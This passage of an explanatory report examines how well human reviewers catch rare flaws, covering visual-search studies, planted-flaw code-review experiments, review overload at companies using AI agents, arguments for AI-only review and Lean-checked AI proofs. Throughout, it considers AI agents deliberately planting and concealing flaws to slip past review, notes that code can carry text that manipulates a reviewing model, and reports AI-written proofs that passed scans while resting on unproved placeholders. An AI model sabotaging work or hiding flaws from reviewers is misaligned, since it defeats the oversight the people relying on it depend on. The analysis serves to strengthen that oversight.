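Many breast-screening programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each scan. Becker and colleagues cite one laboratory study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading. But two readers can still miss many cancers. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* analyses a set of 18,421 mammograms,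 each read by two radiologists. They diagnosed 68 of 105 cancers, or one for about every 540 readings. The other 37 were missed or were interval cancers, which come to light between screenings and may not always have been visible on the scan.

The same study simulated replacing one of the two readers with an AI system. This raised the number of diagnosed cancers to 84 and halved the number of human readings. A version in which AI also decided which scans needed a radiologist found 100 cancers with 11,245 readings, or about 112 per cancer. A simulation cannot show whether radiologists would read as carefully once they knew an AI system had already checked the scans.

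A second reader adds little if both readers miss the same things. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) distinguish chance misses from misses that recur because something about the target or the scene makes the target hard to find.

Other remedies have mostly had disappointing results. The table draws on the review in Becker and colleagues, except for the result on correcting answers, which comes from *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, and the result on rewards, which comes from *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*.

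| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Show searchers which areas they have not yet looked at | Search no more thorough, effect unchanged |
| Film the searchers | Better detection overall, effect unchanged |
| Show half the items at a time | Effect unchanged |
| Impose a delay before the answer | Effect remains |
| Let searchers correct their last answer | Fewer misses in some searches, little change in hard ones |
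| Offer unequal rewards for different targets | Rare targets found faster and more accurately, but rarity matters more than reward |

Feedback that exaggerates how many targets people miss can make them too ready to report targets. Caruso and colleagues describe this effect in a simulated mammography task in which observers looked for cancer.

Becker and colleagues describe work by Taylor and colleagues, who asked searchers which item in each display most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was there. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect, but searchers also picked an item from every harmless display. The effect returned when other researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target. A developer could still ask reviewers to name the most suspicious output in each batch, if it had a better way than a quick yes or no to check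 the outputs they name.

### From pictures to code and research

Caruso and colleagues' 62 comparisons cover medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters. The analysis included only visual searches, so none of the comparisons involved reading code or research for flaws, or picking out phishing messages and security alerts. Checking identity documents is somewhat closer to these tasks, because a person judges whether two faces match. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals failed to detect fake IDs when the fakes were rare.

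Flaws in code have no fixed appearance, which probably makes their rarity more harmful to detection. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes 16 volunteers who learned to spot knives in X-rayed bags more efficiently, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of a different size. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* tried teaching people to recognise harmless items instead, so that an unfamiliar threat would stand out. A code reviewer could similarly learn what sound changes to a particular system look like, as a long-serving engineer already has in part.

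Other differences may weaken the effect. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, people took about three to seven seconds to decide that a target was absent, and some errors in such fast tasks come from pressing the usual button out of habit. A reviewer who has to write down her reasons is less likely to make that mistake, though she can still stop reading early.

The low-prevalence effect is stronger when searchers learn after every answer whether they were right, because they mostly learn that there was nothing to find. A reviewer who approves a change with a hidden flaw may hear nothing for months. Without feedback, people who sort ambiguous cases one at a time can do the opposite and count more things as targets as clear examples become rare. Reviewers judging whether a research result is "suspicious" might therefore start to flag harmless work, which would waste reviewers' time. Which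 tendency would be stronger in code or research review is an open question.

A filter should help in either case, but the one in the earlier weekly example raised the share of bad outputs to only 0.7 percent. That is still below the 1 percent at which Wolfe's observers missed 30 percent of the tools.

Testing this directly on code would take a long time at such low rates. If each review took an hour, one engineer would need about a year to complete the 2,000 trials in Wolfe and colleagues' rarest condition, and she would see only 20 flaws. If a tenth of the outputs had flaws, she would see that many in 200 hours. A test at that rate could still reveal a large effect, since Wolfe's observers missed tools more than twice as often when 10 percent of the images contained one as when 50 percent did.

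## Software developers looking for planted security flaws

The studies of rare targets used pictures, but software researchers have run similar tests with code. They plant security flaws and count how many reviewers find them. Every code change in these experiments contains a flaw, so the experiments measure the hit rate at the highest possible base rate and provide little evidence about how reviewers perform when flaws are rare.

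Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people to review a 160-line change, written in Java, that lets users register for a web service. Of the participants, 71 percent reported at least three years of professional programming and 65 percent said they reviewed code daily. The change contained two planted flaws:

- When a database query fails, the code writes the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. Anyone who can read the log can read the password.
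- The code scrambles stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that runs so fast that an attacker can recover passwords by trying huge numbers of guesses.

Two security engineers found both flaws when they tried the task beforehand, so the 160 lines were enough to reveal them.

Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. The first received no instruction about security. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the same instruction and a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, adapted from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that promotes software security. The other had seven, all relevant to this change. Both included questions that pointed to the planted flaws.

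| Group | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Told to look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Told, with 22-question checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Told, with 7-question checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |
| Everyone | 55 of 150 (37%) | 80 of 150 (53%) |

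Braz and colleagues describe the reviewers who received the instruction as eight times more likely to find a flaw. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups by the number of people who succeeded for each one who failed. With the instruction, 84 people found at least one flaw and 33 found neither, odds of about 2.5 to 1. Without it, 8 found at least one and 25 found neither, odds of about 0.3 to 1. The instruction roughly tripled the probability of finding a flaw, from 24 to 72 percent, but only 43 of the 117 people who received it found both flaws.

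The only person to find the logged password without the instruction worked at a bank that warns its staff about this kind of leak. Most reviewers do not seem to think about security unless someone brings it up. Braz and Bacchelli surveyed 182 code reviewers for *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), and only 9 named security among the problems they look for. Once the survey mentioned security, 111 said they always consider it.

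The instruction also reduces the number of reviewers a company needs. If a company picked reviewers at random from a pool like this one, four who had received the instruction would give it a better than 90 percent chance that at least one spotted the logged password. Without the instruction, it would need about 75, though that number is very rough because only one reviewer without the instruction spotted the password.

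### Why the checklists added so little

Neither checklist worked measurably better than the instruction alone. With groups this small, the study could have missed a gain of about 20 percentage points, so a checklist may still help somewhat. But 22 of the 41 people given the seven-question checklist missed the logged password, even though the checklist pointed to it.

A few participants said they had ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Others lacked the knowledge to answer its questions. One of them considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. A checklist question about whether an algorithm is strong enough helps only if the reviewer knows the answer or looks it up, as a few participants did.

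This fits Manheim and Homewood's distinction between reviewers who overlook a problem they could recognise and reviewers who lack the understanding to spot it. Telling people to think about security helps those who would recognise the flaw if they paid attention to it. People who don't know that MD5 is weak need training, or a colleague who does know.

### Reviewers who knew a flaw was there

In an earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested a stronger warning. They gave 146 people a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The code failed to check what users typed in, and each participant saw one of two versions of this flaw.

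In the version that 80 people reviewed, the code inserts an employee number directly into a database query, so an attacker can enter something that alters the query, a well-known attack called SQL injection. In the other version, which 66 people reviewed, the code accepts a quantity without checking its range, so a user can gain by entering a negative number.

In the first review, 65 percent found the injection flaw but only 21 percent found the missing range check. Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the injection flaw, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the range check, 7 did. This raised the share who found the injection flaw to 81 percent and the share who found the missing range check to 32 percent. The remaining 60 people did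 not find the flaw even after they had been told there was one.

The two flaws have the same underlying cause and similar fixes. One was much easier to find because reviewers already knew the attack. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to catch hidden flaws, because a system that plants one has no reason to pick a well-known kind.

Most people who found the injection flaw on the second attempt said they had needed a reminder to think about security. A few had noticed it the first time but were not confident enough to report it. For them, the warning worked like the looser criterion in the visual searches.

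A warned reviewer may also find an honest error, assume that it explains the warning, and stop looking. The researchers had planted an ordinary bug alongside the security flaw, and eight of the explanations for missing the range check were that the participant had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. The warning also seems to have narrowed what people looked for, since nobody who had missed the ordinary bug the first time reported it when they looked again.

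No group looked again without a warning, so some of the extra finds may have come from reading the code twice alone. The 2022 experiment avoids this problem by comparing separate groups that each reviewed the code once.

### Experience and false alarms

Braz and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment in which Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 programmers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three kinds, including SQL injection. The reviews were not very effective. None of the programmers found all seven vulnerabilities, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate.

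Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some who seemed better may have been readier to object rather than better at telling flawed code from sound code. The later experiments do not resolve this, because nobody in them reviewed a sound change and the false-alarm rate for sound code could not be measured. But reviewers had to point out the planted flaw to score a hit, so they could not do well just by rejecting the change.

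### What reviewers catch and miss in a real project

Experiments with one or two flaws cannot show which kinds are generally hard to find. To compare kinds of flaw, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, searched about 405,000 reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system whose rules require people to review every change. They identified 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect, and traced known defects back to 374 reviews that had missed one. The kinds of defect in the two sets can usefully be compared, but the totals do not show how often reviewers catch security defects, because Paul and colleagues gathered the sets in different ways.

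| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 |
| Badly coordinating tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Controlling access badly | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |
| Failing to verify that data are authentic | 0 | 13 |

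According to Paul and colleagues, reviewers tended to catch defects that show up in a few lines of code and miss those that appear only when the code runs or that require understanding how larger parts of the program fit together. The flawed login change in the earlier example would count as bad access control, one of the kinds of defects that reviewers mostly missed.

The contrast may be partly an artefact of how Paul and colleagues found the cases. They searched review comments for words such as "overflow" and "race", which favours defects that people describe in standard terms. The missed defects came from a list of bugs that someone later found and fixed, so defects that nobody has noticed are in neither set.

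They also looked for features of a review that correlated with catching a defect. Reviewers did better when they took longer, when they had often reviewed the same file before, and when the change touched fewer directories. The odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times as high if the change was a bug fix, perhaps because people read bug fixes more warily, as they do after a warning.

The number of reviewers made no measurable difference, and people who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch a defect. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue and haste as possible reasons. These are only associations, and the busiest reviewers may have been given harder changes. Still, they are consistent with Edmundson and colleagues' result that general experience is a poor predictor of who will find a flaw. For a login change, a company might do better to choose a reviewer who knows the login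 code than the engineer who has reviewed the most changes.

### What this means for escalated outputs

An engineer who receives an escalated output knows that the filter has flagged it, so her hit rate should be closer to that of the reviewers who received a warning or an instruction. Suppose the filter has a 70 percent chance of passing on the week's one bad output, as before, and that output's flaw is like the logged password. The chance of catching it is about 32 percent if she has the hit rate of people told to look for security problems, and about 2 percent if she has that of people told nothing. Telling reviewers why they have received an output takes almost no effort and, on these figures, helps more than any improvement to the filter, since even a perfect filter would raise the 2 percent only to 3.

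The benefit may shrink with use. Participants in the 2021 experiment knew there was a flaw, whereas in the weekly example only about one escalated output in 143 is bad. Engineers may learn to ignore the warnings, as Axelsson expected of operators who see mostly false alarms. None of these experiments ran long enough to show how fast that happens.

Other features of the experiments made the reviewers' task easier than it would be in practice. The changes were short and self-contained, and Braz and colleagues caution that larger ones are harder to review. The flaws followed examples from a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and nobody had disguised them.

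In some ways, though, the participants were worse placed than a company's own engineers. They were unpaid volunteers working online, and they had never seen the program before. The incentive was a five-dollar donation to charity, and they faced no consequences for missing a flaw. Higher stakes might have made them more careful.

These results show that reviewers' hit rate can fall far below 100 percent even when the best experts can still judge the work. An estimate of how well review protects a company should therefore use the hit rate of the people who will do the reviewing, measured on flaws they have not been trained to expect. The results don't demonstrate the ceiling claim, because the flaws were well within human understanding and both security engineers found them.

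### Code written by AI

No well-known experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat these tests with AI-written code, though a lesser-known one may exist. The nearest evidence suggests that people may trust such code too much. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues, who report that programmers skip critical review of AI-generated code and rate it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. If people do trust AI-written code too much, reviewers who are not warned might miss even more flaws in it than they did in the original tests.

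Accidental security flaws are also common in AI-written code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites an analysis of 7,703 public files attributed to AI tools, 12.1 percent of which had at least one detectable weakness. A reviewer looking for a planted flaw in such code would often find an accidental one first and might stop there, as some participants did when they found the ordinary bug.

AI models can do some of this reviewing themselves. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 pieces of code they had written, each with a mathematically proven vulnerability. When asked to review their own code for security, the models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable, or 79 percent. CodeQL, a widely used program that scans code for known weaknesses, detected none of the vulnerabilities in the full set of 90, so a filter built on it alone would have escalated nothing. The models' 79 percent is higher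 than the share of instructed people who found either of Braz and colleagues' flaws, but the code was different and, again, none of it was sound. The flaws were also unintentional, so the models had no reason to conceal them. A model that had planted a flaw might not report it, so a company would need a different, more trusted model to check the code.

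## Code review in companies where AI writes much of the code

Each reviewer in the experiments above had a single short change to read, whereas a company's reviewers face a queue that AI agents have made longer. Company records show how long changes wait and how many of them a person reads. They give little evidence of whether reviewers would detect sabotage, because nobody planted flaws in these companies' code and counted how many got through.

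Most of the records concern *pull requests*, which are sets of changes that a developer or an AI agent submits for review. Someone then merges the changes, which means adding them to the main code, or sends them back for corrections.

### More code and longer reviews

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard researchers Chen and Stratton, used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. A preliminary version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, according to Jellyfish. By October 2026 the study covered 300 million work events between 2021 and March 2026, from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026).

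The study compared each company before and after it adopted AI agents that write and submit code on their own. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* describes the method as difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over the same months at companies that adopted at other times. This removes trends that affect every company, but not the effect of companies choosing when to adopt, since one that expects a busy year may adopt sooner. By the end of the period, 95 percent of the companies had agents, which left few companies without them for comparison.

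The table gives the results that the press reported in October, before the paper's November revision. The review times in days come from TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

| Measure | After adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | up 30% |
| Pull requests | up 23% |
| Average time from submission to merging | up 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days |
| Share of pull requests sent back for changes | nearly doubled |
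| Comments per pull request | up 35% |
| Share of employees who review code | up 14% |
| Completed features | no significant change |

Together, the second and third rows imply a much longer queue. If developers submit 100 pull requests a day and each takes 7.03 days, about 700 are open at any moment. With 123 a day at 10.48 days each, nearly 1,300 are open.

Total employment did not change significantly, so a 14 percent larger share of reviewers means roughly 14 percent more of them. Each then has about 8 percent more pull requests, with more discussion on each one. Some of that discussion comes from AI reviewers, which wrote 23 percent of review comments. By March 2026, 80 percent of the companies used them. Infobae reports that AI reviewers took part in 10.8 percent of pull requests, while *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* gives the same figure as their share of all reviews.

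The extra comments and corrections suggest that people at these companies kept reading closely and let the review queue grow. But the code may also have gotten worse, so that reviewers paying the same attention found more to correct. Jellyfish writes that code quality did not seem to suffer, but reviewers may have caught the problems first.

Slower review does not by itself explain why the companies finished no more software. If every change takes three and a half days longer, features arrive later, but just as many arrive each month. The extra pull requests must have gone into something other than more features or bigger ones, since TecnoAndroid reports that the size and complexity of these tasks did not change either. Perhaps each feature now takes more code and more rounds of correction, or another stage, such as testing or deciding what to build, limits how many features the companies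 finish.

Researchers at MIT and the Wharton School found a similar gap between code written and software released. In an early version of their study, which covered over 100,000 developers, agents that work alongside a person raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and software releases by only 20 percent, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* also attributes the gap to human bottlenecks in the tasks that people lead after the code is written.

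### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written.

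The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI systems reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Approvals without any comment doubled.

The share of pull requests with human review fell from 89 to 68 percent while the total roughly tripled. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, about 110 had no human review. Later, about 990 of every 3,100 had none, nine times as many. If reviewers did not choose which ones to skip, the chance that a person reviews a given bad change fell by about a quarter. The silent approvals suggest that reviewers may also be catching a smaller share of the bad changes they do review, though an approval without comment can also follow a careful reading.

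These reviewers seem to have done the opposite of those in Chen and Stratton's data, who commented more and took longer. The target may be part of the reason. When a company counts merged pull requests, slow reviews lower the number everyone is trying to raise.

He and colleagues found no rise in the rate at which engineers undid changes or had to fix them after merging. This is fairly good evidence that lighter human review, with AI review added, did not let through a larger share of the unintentional errors that soon cause visible problems. It is much weaker evidence about hidden flaws, because engineers undo a change when something breaks, and a well-hidden flaw may break nothing until somebody exploits it.

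Records from open-source projects give conflicting evidence on whether people are reviewing less. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of merged pull requests from AI agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 this had fallen towards 14 percent, about the same as for human-written pull requests. But for 40.1 percent of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had put the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

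*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks only at open-source projects for AI research. It finds that human comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by roughly half since early 2024. About 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI still get a formal human review, compared with less than 30 percent of those from accounts that submit large numbers of pull requests automatically.

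### What reviewers report

Interviews and surveys can show whether reviewers felt they had read enough, which records cannot. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most with heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Only about 9 percent of those invited gave usable answers, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to reply.

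Among survey respondents who could compare reviewing before and after AI began writing code, 56 percent said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22 percent said it had become easier. At least half the time, 41 percent felt pressure to review faster and 35 percent reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Forty-nine percent now more often met authors who could not explain their own changes, while 26 percent met them less often.

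One interviewee said that reviewers used to read a colleague's code less closely if it usually worked, which left more time for code from riskier authors. When AI may have written the code, the colleague's record is a poor guide to its quality, and every pull request needs the scrutiny that an intern's would get.

AI review did not clearly make it easier for reviewers to keep up. Newman and colleagues looked at whether and how often people had used AI for reviewing, and whether and how often they had seen AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed. None of these four measures was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty.

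This doesn't show that AI review fails, because overloaded reviewers have more reason to try it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could take up eight hours a day. Of the survey's respondents, 78 percent said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 percent said that it had made their reviews faster. The survey doesn't show whether they would have been further behind without it.

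Part of the time saved goes into checking the AI reviewer. Of the people who saw AI comments, 89 percent had checked whether they were valid or relevant. More than half of respondents said that the comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46 percent worried at least half the time that their own review was not thorough enough after relying on AI.

In the survey, 71 percent said their own reviewing had shifted towards larger questions, such as a change's design and purpose. Interviewees explained that AI could now clear up many of the details. This division of work may be sensible for accidental errors. But both flaws in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues were details: a password written to a log and a weak algorithm. A reviewer who leaves details to an AI system depends on how often that system catches such flaws.

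### The argument for ending human code review

If reviewers can't keep up and often skim, a company might do better to take them out of the process. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues for this. It is a position paper without new data, and its case runs roughly as follows:

1. Human reviewers were never good at finding deep errors in logic. Most of their comments concern style, small improvements and questions about intent.
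2. Code from an AI agent is harder still to judge by reading. It can run to hundreds of plausible, consistent lines whose errors appear only when someone runs the tests or traces how data move through the program. Reviewers approve it because it looks right, so their approval gives no real assurance.
3. Agents will keep producing more code while the number of reviewers stays about the same. The queue grows, and review under time pressure becomes a formality.
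4. Review already takes 10 to 15 percent of developers' working hours at large organisations. As AI reviewers improve, fewer defects remain that only a person would catch, but a person's time costs as much as before.

Monperrus concludes that one AI agent should review the code another writes. People would step in when the reviewing agent is unsure or a change is risky enough, and they would still make decisions about new architecture and about regulated code for which a named person must be accountable.

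The evidence supports the third step best, since the load on each reviewer doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied. The second step is too strong, because developers who knew to look for security problems found the logged password 46 percent of the time, which is some assurance worth having for a rare and serious flaw.

The conclusion also needs evidence that agents catch the problems human reviewers catch. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, most of which the best agents now resolve. In that test, the agent is told that a problem exists and automatic tests score its answer, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has pointed out. The paper also cites studies in which AI review comments were about as good as those of trained people in a significant fraction of cases, but this doesn't show how they compared in the rest.

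Monperrus answers several objections to AI code review. An AI reviewer may approve a bad change without any sign of doubt, so Monperrus proposes requiring agreement among several agents built on different models. A model may also overlook the kinds of security weakness it tends to introduce when writing code, so Monperrus would have specialised models check security. Code can contain text that manipulates the model reading it, and Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this. Requiring several agents to agree fails, as a panel of experts does, when they all miss the same problem.

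The proposal is a form of escalation in which people review only risky and uncertain changes, so no person would see a bad change that the reviewing agent considers routine. Monperrus is also mainly concerned with accidental errors rather than agents that might insert flaws deliberately.

### Concerns that AI reviewers miss

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, tested whether AI reviewers raise the same concerns as people. They studied instruction files rather than ordinary code. These files tell AI agents in plain language how to behave in a software project, for example which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. No automatic test can show that a rule in such a file is true or necessary, yet one careless line can change what an agent does throughout the project. In one project, a reviewer noticed that a new permission might let the agent read a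 file of secret settings and send its contents to a language model.

People often fail to check these instruction files. Of 2,870 pull requests that changed one, 71.9 percent received no substantive review of that change. In a third of all the pull requests, reviewers commented on something else but not on the instructions. When people did comment on the file, 74 percent of their comments raised a real concern, compared with 57 percent of AI reviewers' comments.

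A person and an AI system both reviewed the instructions in 446 pull requests, 139 of which contained an AI-written instruction file. In 109 of the 139, or 78 percent, the person raised at least one concern that the AI had missed, so removing the person would have lost those concerns. The count does not measure how often the AI noticed something that the person had missed.

Yang and colleagues then ran three AI reviewers on past pull requests, with access to each project's full files. They checked how many of 1,912 concerns raised by human reviewers the AI reviewers also found. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, found 3.9 percent, Claude Code 3.2 percent and Codex 1.3 percent. Together the three found 6.9 percent. The most common human concern was that the file left out something the agent needed. Human reviewers had also caught 38 references to things that never existed in the project,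 such as an invented folder, and the AI reviewers caught none of them.

Most of the missed concerns were substantive, since the author of the change acted on 71 percent of those with a known outcome. That share is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the author's response as one sign that a concern was valid.

AI reviews earned credit only for repeating points that a person had already made, so the 3.9 percent recovery rate doesn't measure how many of their points were valid. A review full of other valid points would have scored zero. Two people reading the same file might not overlap much either, so ranking people above AI would require the same comparison between human reviewers. Low effort may also have reduced the rate, since about a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters long and dismissed the change in a sentence.

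AI reviewers do far better on ordinary code in other tests that Yang and colleagues cite. Individual tools find 20 to 32 percent of the reference concerns on one benchmark, and the best tool scores 73 to 77 percent on another, so the figures depend heavily on the test. Monperrus's argument about routine code could still hold, since compilers and tests also catch mistakes there. The argument is much weaker for questions that only judgement can settle, such as whether a rule should exist.

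### Wait, skim, sample or automate

A company with more code than its reviewers can read has to make a trade-off. Suppose it receives 200 pull requests a week, one of them bad, and its reviewers have time to read 100 properly. If they properly read the bad one, they have a 40 percent chance of catching the problem.

The company can make the changes wait. Every pull request then eventually gets a proper reading, and the company keeps its 40 percent chance of catching the bad one before it does harm. But the backlog grows by 100 a week, so after three months a new change waits behind about 1,300 others, or 13 weeks' work. Urgent security fixes may have to wait too. The company therefore has to find more reviewers or slow down the agents. The companies Chen and Stratton studied moved some people into reviewing, and their average wait grew by only about half.

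Code changes made by AI agents wait more than five times as long for review as other changes, according to LinearB figures in ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. LinearB, which sells tools for this problem, analysed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. ETN suggests that an agent's change may have no clear owner to see it through review.

If the reviewers skim instead, they can look at all 200 changes by spending half as long on each. Someone will then see the bad change but will be less likely to catch it, and nobody has measured how much less likely. A quick reading may still catch a function known to be dangerous, but it will probably miss flaws that depend on how distant parts of the program fit together. Those were the defects that reviewers of Chromium OS mostly missed even before agents wrote much code. Managers also can't easily detect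 skimming, because a glance and an hour's study are each recorded as one review.

Sampling means reading 100 changes properly and letting the rest through. If reviewers choose at random, the chance of catching the bad change halves from 40 percent to 20 percent, so skimming everything is better only if the chance of a catch stays above 20 percent at half the reading time. If a filter has a 70 percent chance of putting the bad change among the 100, the chance of a catch is 28 percent. Many developers already choose for themselves. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40 percent said they now sort their review queue by importance or by where they can add most. A company that sampled openly would at least know which changes nobody had read, and could go back to them if it later found a problem.

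Meta has automated part of its code review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of lines in each human-submitted change had roughly doubled in a year, while changes per developer had risen by 51 percent. Together these imply about three times as much code per developer. Meta's system, called RADAR, scores the risk of each change, has a language model review it and runs fixed checks. Low-risk changes can go through without a human reviewer, which leaves people more time to review the others.

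If such a system took over 100 of the 200 pull requests in the example, the reviewers could read the other 100 properly. The overall chance of catching a flaw would stay at 40 percent or more as long as the system caught at least 40 percent of the flaws in its half. The reviewers would lose some time to any sound changes that the system wrongly flagged. A score that predicts accidents may also miss a flaw that an agent has made to look routine.

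Newman and colleagues found that the remedy developers most often named as helpful was expecting authors to review their own pull requests, by hand or with AI, before a reviewer sees them. This saves reviewers' time and should remove many honest errors, but it offers no protection when the author is an AI system that planted a flaw. It may even make the flaw harder to catch, because reviewers will find problems less often once most ordinary mistakes are gone, and people searching images miss more of their targets when targets are rare.

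## A 166-page AI proof of a famous problem in mathematics

A code reviewer has to judge whether a change works and whether it is what the company wanted. In mathematics, a program can do most of the first task. A *formal proof* is a proof written as code so that a small program can check each step. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its checking program is called the kernel. One reply to the ceiling claim was that machine-checked proofs can replace reading. The most striking case so far is from September 2026, when mathematicians came to believe a proof that nobody was publicly known to have read in full.

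### How the agents found it

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem is whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always continue to do so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

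On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a blowup can happen. A week earlier, the company had heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and it set groups of AI agents running on an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Two are claims that the motion stays smooth and two are claims that it can break down, and OpenAI gave the two sides to separate groups.

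Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, about a fluid without internal friction, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalize it in Lean and check it.

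Nobody could have read all the text the agents produced. OpenAI reports about 130 billion output tokens (short pieces of text), or 97.5 billion words at 0.75 words per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,250 years to read them. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, and these alone would take more than 22 working years to read at a minute each.

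Mathematicians can ignore all of this and judge the proof from the finished argument alone, but anyone who wanted to know how the agents had behaved during those 88 hours could not ignore it. The finished argument is also long. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, gives its size as 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about ten months to read the Lean code. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) roughly estimates that writing it by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, or 66 working years.

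### What Lean checks

Checking a theorem in Lean involves four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem as code, along with definitions of any terms that Lean's shared library of mathematics does not already define.
2. Someone writes the proof as code. Lean expands it into a complete chain of small inferences.
3. The kernel goes through the chain and confirms that each inference follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved. If one does not, it rejects the proof.
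4. On request, Lean lists every axiom the theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones.

People have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof, so the kernel's designers kept it small enough for people to inspect. In the earlier formula, *r* is 1 because the kernel examines every step, and *s*, its hit rate for invalid steps, is as close to 1 as any in this field. A system trying to plant a flaw would therefore gain nothing by putting it in the reasoning.

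The theorem's statement, definitions or assumptions could still be flawed. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that these are usually far shorter than the proof, so people have much less to read.

### What Lean leaves to people

**Unproved placeholders.** Lean lets an author mark a step as "to be proved later" and carry on as if it were true. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) listed the axioms behind every compiled proof that a small AI model had written for a set of competition problems. In one setting, with 128 attempts at each problem, they rejected 19 proofs that relied on a placeholder, all of which had passed the usual scan for placeholders. Gusev and Bernal Neira give the total number of apparent successes in that setting as 44, so 43 percent of them were not proofs.

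That rate comes from one model and one set of problems. Vamshi and Yang found fewer such proofs (eight) when the same model made the same number of attempts without their search method, though they do not attribute the difference to the method. The check that exposed these proofs is automatic and takes little effort, but someone has to run it before announcing that a proof has passed.

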